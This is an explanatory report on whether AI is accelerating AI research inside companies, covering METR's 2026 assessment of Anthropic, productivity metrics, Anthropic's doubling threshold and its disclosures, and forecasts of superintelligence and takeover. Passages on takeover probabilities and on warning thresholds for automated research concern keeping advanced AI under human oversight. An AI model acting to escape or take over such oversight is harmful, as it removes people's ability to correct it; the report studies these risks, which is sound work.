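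High scores may also be weak evidence of how well a model does ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them led Epoch's index. According to *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, benchmarks can usually rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, so Ord's warning about the choice of scale applies to them too.

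Public charts also leave out models that companies have not released. METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, and it skips some public models. In spring 2026, METR listed Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a measurement.

A change in the delay before release can make public results appear to accelerate when internal progress is steady, or hide a real acceleration. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by one point a month, and the delay before release shrinks from six months to three over a year. The public record then rises by 15 points instead of 12, so progress appears to have sped up by a quarter. If the delay instead grows from three months to six, only nine months of internal progress become public that year. Internal progress could then speed up by a third and the public record would still rise by 12 points.

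## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research inside companies

A company usually uses a new AI model in its own research before releasing it, so a feedback loop would show up inside the company first. Suppose a model starts saving researchers time in January. They finish more experiments by March, use the results to train a better model by June, and release it in September. Outsiders who follow benchmark scores would see nothing for eight months, while records of how staff spend their time would change immediately. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks show what models can do, but that measuring how much they speed up AI development requires evidence from inside the companies.

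Anthropic's unreleased models are inconsistent with a single jump in otherwise steady progress. Adding the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times the old rate to about 1.9. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at the company's public models could reasonably have concluded that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

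METR published the most thorough outside assessment of this evidence on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR did not try the unreleased models itself and that Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

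The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

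Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is not real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The new slope may also partly reflect a jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph with a jump at the first Mythos model. The points fit quite well, but only if progress after the jump is also faster, at 1.63 times the earlier slope. This reading still implies some acceleration, though less than METR's headline figure.

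METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the increase and other causes for about 0.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

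Outsiders can't check most of this. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could say only what kinds of evidence were missing, which included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

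METR also disclosed weaknesses in the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. It warned that the estimate could be too high if the earlier period was unusually slow, or too low if Anthropic was closer to automating research than it appeared. The benchmarks were also becoming too easy for the newest models.

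### Counting code, tasks and workdays

The simplest measure is the share of code that AI writes. The Decoder reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code going into Anthropic's products and systems in the second quarter of 2026. This share is a poor measure of speed, because the remaining work may take most of the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. If coding takes half the time on a project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before. The share also stops being useful as it nears 100%, which may be when the largest changes begin.

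In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a broader measure, the share of research and development work that AI leads. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, messages and documents, and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

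By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Claude did the rating itself, which is the measure's obvious weakness. AI can also take over a task without making it faster, and the tasks that people keep may determine the overall pace.

It is easy to extrapolate these figures badly, because the result depends on the curve chosen. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August gives 51% by February 2027 and about 76% by that August. But many technologies spread along an S-shaped curve, where the odds (the share AI leads divided by the share it doesn't) grow by a constant factor. That curve gives about 92% by February 2027. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates that Claude will be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and will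 plausibly be close to automating it fully by the end of that year.

OpenAI measures how many workdays its agents put in for each human workday. This ratio tracks the amount of AI labour more directly than the share of code written by AI does, but it doesn't measure what that labour achieves. An agent that spends a day on a useless experiment raises the ratio as much as one that finds an important improvement. The ratio can also rise just because agents become cheaper to run and staff give them less valuable work.

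### Asking staff how much faster they are

Companies can also ask their staff how much AI helps, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median technical worker said AI had made them three times as fast. When asked about the value of their work, respondents gave lower estimates, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times. Speed tends to rise more than value, possibly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. On one version of the value question, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027.

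Anthropic's own survey in March 2026 reported a median productivity gain of four times from AI. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubts that this figure can be taken literally. Taken literally, it would mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as if all its technical staff worked four times as fast without AI at everything they do, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers a gain that large very unlikely.

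METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys in its February 2026 risk report. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and how Anthropic framed the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the model in question posed very little risk of automating research and then causing a catastrophe, but thought the survey was poor evidence for that. It asked Anthropic to report measures that would change earlier.

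Controlled trials don't rely on people's impressions. In early 2025 METR let experienced programmers use AI on some tasks, chosen at random, but not on others. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. This method has become harder to use as AI has improved. In a later trial, programmers tended to hold back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and some of the keenest users did not take part. METR (2026) therefore treats the result as a probable lower bound, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have affected who took part. Surveys probably overstate the speed-up, so the true figure is likely to lie between the survey and trial results, but that range is wide.

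### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to get from code to research output with a standard economic formula. It treats research as a product of two inputs:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Anthropic had reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If β is 50% and the amount of other work stays the same, research output is multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa is unsure about β, and the same formula gives a multiplier of 1.9 if β is 30% and 4.3 if it is 70%.

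The result depends much less on whether extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If it can't, researchers will spend less time coding as coding gets faster, so AI must have sped up coding enormously for them to produce eight times as much code. A smaller speed-up is enough if extra code can replace other work, because researchers will then spend nearly all their time coding.

| Can extra code replace other work? | Speed-up in coding needed | Time now spent coding | Research output |
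|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately (the simple formula) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Very well | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The estimates are this close partly by luck, because the two effects nearly cancel when code output has risen about 7.4-fold. The increase in code also rules out the most pessimistic case, in which extra code is useless without a matching amount of other work. In that case, researchers who had spent half their time coding could at most have doubled their code output.

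Kwa's main caveat is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write longer programs. In METR's early trial, ten programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase in code output is about 4.4-fold, and the estimate of research output falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Longer code can't easily explain the whole trend, though, because code output rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level after AI was already writing most of the code.

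Some of the new code may also be barely useful. For example, Kwa's colleagues have made a chart of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, which nobody would have coded by hand. Researchers may spend more time coding than they should because it has become more fun. The average covers anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, so it could rise if occasional contributors stopped, though Kwa thinks this is unlikely.

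On the other hand, the calculation leaves out AI's help with work other than coding. If AI made that other work 1.3 times as productive, the result would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for the effect of coding agents alone, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

Research also needs compute, so 2.8 times the output per researcher means less than 2.8 times the progress. Kwa uses Greenblatt's suggested weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. Raising 2.83 to the power 0.55 gives an overall speed-up of 1.77 times. On these weights, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of progress.

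### A threshold of two, in practice

This difference matters because Anthropic had promised to watch for a doubling. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. According to the summary of the July 2026 wording in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI rather than from compute or other inputs.

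Anthropic and its reviewers reached different verdicts within a few months.

| Date in 2026 | Who judged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic, on Mythos Preview | "Well short" of a lasting doubling due to AI |
| August | Anthropic, public risk report | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Anthropic, private version of the report | Central estimate just below 2, but plausibly above it |
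| Early November | Anthropic, stock market filing | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | Plausibly crossed already by the models of 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra | Apparently crossed |

The two August versions were based on the same research but would have given readers different impressions. Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was defensible because the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it left out that the judgment was a close one.

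Public commentary on the August report also hinted at trouble. The blog post *AI hallucinating misleading information* pointed out that Anthropic showed capabilities growing faster than linearly while denying that the pace had doubled. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), another commentary, noted that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low but sounded less sure, because its best task-based tests had become too easy.

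In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. This is compatible with the conclusion that the threshold had been crossed, because crossing it was meant to be an early warning. But METR's view was published nearly four months after 15 July. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier pace, it made as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in about seven and a half months.

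The precise threshold of 2 did not prevent disagreement, because the measurement was much less precise, with METR's interval running from 1.5 to 2.8. The policy requires only that Anthropic "expect" a doubling and that AI be a plausible cause, so Cotra's reading seems closer to the text than Anthropic's "may imminently". But the company didn't say how confident it had to be, and it had to judge its own case while preparing to sell shares to the public.

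Kwa argues that a different problem is that the threshold would be met late. By his figures, coding would have to be more than 90% automated before the pace of progress doubled. The threshold also excludes growth in compute. If compute grew eightfold over two years while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, research would be progressing about five times as fast by the time the threshold was met.

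On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow its improvement of AI capabilities, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra took no part in her employer's assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. She argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast.

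Cotra treats capabilities as the product of training compute and better algorithms, so the growth rates of compute and algorithms add up. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. If total growth goes from 1 to 2 while compute still supplies 0.5, algorithms must supply 1.5, three times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

Speeding up progress in algorithms takes a proportionally larger increase in labour, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute matter equally, progress in algorithms grows only with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the labour needed to maintain the new pace keeps rising. Cotra's rough estimate for late 2026 is ten times the labour.

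She compares this to every researcher having ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. Having ten times as many people would achieve less, because people in large teams slow each other down. The estimate roughly agrees with informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put the gain from internal models at about 12 times, though staff have overestimated such gains before.

The speed-up compounds if better models make researchers faster and faster researchers build better models sooner. Cotra says a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. According to Mowshowitz, the assessment persuaded many people to bring their forecasts forward. He had expected a result like this and thought they should have done so earlier.

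The best reply to Cotra is that her chain of steps magnifies errors in its first number. Under her assumptions about equal shares, an overall speed-up of R requires a labour speed-up of (2R − 1)², before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall speed-up, R | Where it comes from | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | METR, all developers | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 | METR, main estimate | 7.8 times |
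| 2.8 | METR, top of the 95% interval | 21 times |

The lowest figure is close to Kwa's estimate for coding agents a few months earlier, and the highest would mean that Anthropic's research had already changed radically. These figures are also based on the assumption that AI caused the whole acceleration, while METR attributes about 80% of it to AI.

Even if the factor of ten is right, it measures only how much AI helps now. Whether the help compounds depends on how much more the next model adds compared with how much harder the next discoveries are. A pace that doubled once and then held steady would also fit METR's public data. Cotra's case is stronger than a simple extrapolation because METR looked for bottlenecks and found none that would obviously stop further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis.

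### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The writer Ramez Naam doubts that even full automation of AI research would cause a runaway. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. That would put Burtsev's reproduction number between about 0.1 and 0.2, below the critical value of 1.

Several of Naam's reasons concern diminishing returns. Sustaining the pace of progress has taken exponentially more resources, and ideas keep getting harder to find, so companies may need better AI just to keep their current pace. He also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest and that impressive figures for AI use lead to much smaller gains in progress. For example, even on Kwa's fairly generous assumptions, an eightfold rise in code yields a 1.77-fold rise in the pace of research.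 Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology. He concedes that forecasters have often underestimated AI, that he could be doing the same, and that better data are needed.

Naam also saw no sign of acceleration, but later evidence has weakened this part of his case. He published it on 27 September, and less than six weeks later METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* answers another part. It accepts that limited compute and long training runs would slow the loop down, but argues that better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If that continued, each round could take less time and compute than the last, and progress could keep accelerating despite the bottlenecks.

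METR's finding does not refute the rest of Naam's argument. He and Cotra agree that AI must keep adding more labour just to maintain a given pace, but disagree about whether it will add enough. The next year of Anthropic's data could favour one view over the other. If compute and hiring stay on their old trends and the pace falls back, AI's help is growing too slowly to offset the increasing difficulty of the problems, as Naam expects. If the pace settles at about twice the old rate, AI's help is roughly keeping up with that difficulty. If the pace keeps rising, Cotra's extrapolation becomes much more plausible. To tell these cases apart early, an outsider would need to separate algorithmic progress from growth in compute, but Anthropic redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress.

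## Expert forecasts and market prices as warnings

Anthropic kept most of the evidence about its pace of research private, so outsiders have to judge the prospects from the little they can see. Forecasting tournaments record such judgements as probabilities and score them later, while financial markets reflect them in prices. Both combine many people's knowledge, so they might warn of a jump that no single curve of past progress shows.

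### How far forecasters underestimated AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts took part over four months. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that helped others forecast accurately.

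By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
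| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Progress in language models lay behind all four results, so the four mistakes were not independent. The forecasters greatly overestimated progress in making hydrogen from renewable electricity and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

Over the 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but there was no evidence that it beat the formula. The formula did well partly because many of the quantities changed slowly. It would miss an abrupt jump.

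Forecasts over one year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, most of whom found the survey through a newsletter or posts on X. Half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were 20 points too low for a cybersecurity test and 7 points too high for a coding test.

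Their largest error was on the combined income of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which ended 2025 at an annual rate of $30.4 billion, nearly twice the median forecast of $16 billion. Many forecasters had assumed that income would double or triple in a year, but it rose about 4.8-fold. Tripling every year would have produced the same income after 17 months, so the jump put income only about five months ahead of that pace. Even Cotra, who came third in the survey, had to raise her forecast for 2026 soon after making it.

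The institute also surveys 339 experts from universities, companies and policy groups every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Most of the panel rejected the forecasts of AI company leaders, who expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this would happen, the median forecast date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

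The same survey asked experts how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours.

METR's recent trend would have been a better guide. If time horizons double every 131 days, a horizon of 1.5 hours grows to about 5.8 hours by the end of the year. The older, long-run doubling time of 196 days gives 3.7 hours, close to the experts' median forecast, but the newest models were improving faster than that trend. METR estimated both doubling times for 50% reliability, so the comparison with the experts' forecast is rough.

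### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave this an 8% chance, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

They scored the bet in bits, where one bit means that one forecaster gave the outcome twice the probability the other did. Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8), or one bit, if AI won gold. Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit, if it didn't. Someone who trusted the two equally beforehand could give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a gold, or Christiano 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky after a failure. AI reached the gold standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

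Christiano had written beforehand that this result might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limited the speed of progress more than the slow growth of AI models did. But he didn't think the bet tested whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. Both men thought a gold medal unlikely, so neither forecast would have served as a warning. One commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%.

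### Problems worth a million dollars

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of its Millennium Prize Problems. In 2025 the median expert on the panel gave about a 20% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%.

About a year later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. On 20 November an Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude models. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counts dozens of open problems that AI solved or helped solve within a few months.

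A forecast can earn an excellent score without warning of the event that matters. The panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* interviews Dan Mayland, who gave only a 2% chance for 2027 because of this rule. He will almost certainly be right, although AI had solved such a problem by September 2026.

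Mayland's forecast for 2030 was 40%, twice the panel's median. His main reason was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems. OpenAI's solution came roughly 20 months after that remark, so Hassabis's timing was nearly right, though he was talking about DeepMind. Company leaders make many predictions, so one success is only weak evidence that outsiders should trust them more.

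On the forecasting website Metaculus, the question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median forecast of December 2035. Only 17 people had answered, and the question requires AI to work independently and the proof to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. In Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Yudkowsky remarks that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. He calls the proof the result that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign.

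Some people have changed their minds. The mathematician Daniel Litt bet that AI would not write a paper good enough for a prestigious journal, and conceded in August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. But Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains that others name a new milestone as soon as AI reaches the old one, much as Yudkowsky predicted in his fire alarm argument.

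### The revisions of autumn 2026

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that estimate to about 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported in August that the group's forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029.

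Less than three months later, all the authors thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's assessment of Anthropic as the biggest single reason. They calculate from that assessment that AI alone has sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. Even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

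The group then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, which gave a median date of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date is fragile because the model had given the new figure a probability below 4%, which is also a reason to doubt the model. Filtering the simulations assumes that the equations are right and only the inputs were wrong. The group looked for the source of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

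Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported in November (*"I was seriously wrong"*). Paul Christiano's forecast changed even more. In 2022 he gave transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040. He now saw a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government would arrive within a year if nobody slowed down, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his estimate for an actual takeover. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

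These forecasts are hard to reconcile with a slow takeoff under Christiano's old test, which requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles within one year. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and soon doubled world output within a year, there would be no time for the four-year doubling. The takeoff could still pass the test if the economy took several years to respond.

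Others expect a longer wait. The AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He still expects impressive results in 2027, including AI that can beat any video game on Steam. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about future benchmark scores and still disagree about how close those scores bring AI to automating everything. Naam's argument that the feedback loop is too weak also supports a longer wait.

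### One finding, counted many times

Much of this wave of revisions goes back to one report by METR. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes both the AI Futures Project's update and Christiano's new predictions as reactions to it. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was already shortening his forecasts when he heard Christiano's interview, which he says pushed him to shorten them further (*Timelines are getting crazy short*, 2026).

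Anyone who counts each forecaster's revision as new evidence will become far too confident when the forecasters are all responding to the same report. Suppose METR's finding is three times as likely if AI will replace the best researchers in 2027 as if it won't. Someone who put the chance of replacement at 20% should then raise it to 43%. If they instead tripled the odds once for each of five forecasters who had read the report, they would reach 98%.

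Because the forecasts share a source, they could also all be wrong for the same reason. METR's estimate for all developers was only 1.4, and if that figure is closer to the truth, everyone who relied on 1.9 has revised their forecasts too far. The AI Futures Project used several methods, but more than one of them depends on records from Anthropic.

The revisions are still some evidence. Any of the forecasters could have found a mistake in METR's work, so their agreement suggests there was no obvious one. The mathematical results are also partly separate evidence, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came ten days after the AI Futures Project's update. But these results mostly show what AI can do when a computer can check the answer.

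Mowshowitz puts the chance that an AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He thinks many forecasters should have changed their forecasts earlier. If he is right, the sudden change in opinion in November shows when people accepted the evidence, not when AI progress sped up.

### Why interest rates should rise

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations might be a better guide than surveys. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish examined this possibility in a 2024 working paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. A real interest rate is the rate after inflation. In the standard theory of how people divide their spending between the present and the future, it is roughly

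r = ρ + γg + δ

Here ρ is impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and δ is the lender's yearly chance of dying. The number γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer soon, or to die soon, have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer a higher rate to persuade them to lend.

Suppose the rate at which people discount the future (ρ) is 1%, the weight on growth (γ) is 1, expected growth (g) is 2% and the yearly risk of extinction (δ) is zero. The real interest rate is then 3%. If everyone expected 20% growth instead, it would be 21%. With 2% growth and a 10% yearly risk of extinction, it would be about 13%. Expecting either much faster growth or extinction therefore raises real interest rates.

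Real investors would be uncertain, which weakens the signal. The next table uses the same values of ρ and γ for a ten-year loan. In it, growth stays at 2% for five years and then has some chance of jumping to 20%.

| Chance of the jump in growth | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.6% |
| One in three | 5.2% |
| Certain | 12.0% |

A one in three chance of explosive growth raises real interest rates by only about a quarter as much as certainty would, because lenders value repayment most in the futures where they are not rich. Ordinary monetary policy can move rates by more than that. The real yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from about −1% in 2021 to over 2% in 2023, mainly because the central bank was fighting inflation.

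A high near-term risk of catastrophe would be easier to see in interest rates. If lenders shared Christiano's 10% estimate for a takeover within a year, and expected their money to be worthless afterwards, they would charge roughly 11 percentage points more interest on a one-year loan.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) concludes from interest rates and share prices that investors saw little chance of transformative AI by 2043. Chow and his co-authors find that, across many countries, real interest rates have tended to be higher when people expected faster growth. In mid-2025 the ten-year US real yield was about 2%, which suggests that investors did not expect a large jump in growth.

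That is some evidence about what investors believed, but the theory could fail in several ways. The g in the equation is the growth of lenders' own consumption. If lenders expect a few AI companies to get the gains while they themselves lose their jobs, they may save more, and rates could fall. To bet on a catastrophe, people who foresee it would have to borrow heavily and spend the money beforehand, but banks limit such borrowing. Rates could also rise because companies are borrowing to build data centres, whether or not the investment pays off.

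### Falling share prices and rising forecasts

If investors expected transformative AI, shares in companies that own or supply it should in theory rise, and shares in companies it could replace should fall. In autumn 2026, however, AI shares fell while forecasters were moving their predicted dates earlier. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% on 5 November, the day METR published its assessment. According to 24/7 Wall St., chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November.

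Reuters attributed the fall on 5 November to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and the effect of the US elections on data centre construction. Later that month the chip company Nvidia lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the market fell so far that President Trump intervened to reinstate him.

None of these causes requires slower progress in AI. A share is worth the profits its owners can expect to keep, and competition or regulation could reduce those profits even if the technology advanced faster than expected. Expectations of rapid growth also raise interest rates, which makes distant profits worth less today. In the consumption model with γ equal to 1, the effects of higher future profits and higher interest rates cancel exactly for a share in the whole economy. AI share prices are therefore a poor measure of how soon a jump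 will come.

### What forecasts and prices could add

If progress steepens into a jump, forecasters should gradually bring forward the date they expect it. Long-term interest rates should also rise years beforehand, because a ten-year loan made then would extend into the period of fast growth. So far, forecasters have tended to be slow to recognize how fast progress is. Extending the recent trend would have predicted both the benchmark results of 2025 and the time horizons of 2026 earlier than they did.

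If there is a hidden threshold, forecasts and prices are most useful when people who can see the hidden quantity take part. In a private risk report in August 2026, Anthropic already estimated its speed-up at close to two, while the AI Futures Project's model gave a very low probability to a speed-up of 1.7 by November. The outside forecasters caught up within three months, but only because METR published its findings. Three months is a large part of the remaining time for someone who expects the decisive events in 2027.

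Prices face similar delays. Anthropic's shares began trading publicly only on 19 November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), and the law restricts trading by employees who know about unpublished results. Investors in other companies could still have acted on rumours, but they would have had to guess which shares would benefit.

Under the sudden-acceleration account, forecasters can estimate the odds of a switch but not its date. If there is a 2% chance every year of a switch that ends in catastrophe, lenders who know this will ask for about two extra percentage points of interest every year. The higher rate would show that they took the danger seriously, but it would not rise as the switch approached.

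## How early an alarm can sound and how often it would be wrong

An alarm is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond and is right often enough for people to act on it. Waiting for more data makes an alarm more reliable but leaves less time to respond. Li and colleagues calculated how much time is lost in a very favourable case, where an observer sees every improvement in AI and knows exactly when it arrived.

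### An observer who sees everything

The model turns the feedback equation into a series of separate improvements, each of which multiplies AI capability by the same factor. The wait for the next improvement is random, like the wait for a radioactive atom to decay. The average wait stays the same if progress is steady, but shrinks by a fixed percentage with each improvement if progress is accelerating. The acceleration per improvement, ℓ, is the amount by which each improvement raises the logarithm of the rate of improvements, so an ℓ of 0.01 means that each improvement makes the next come about 1% faster.

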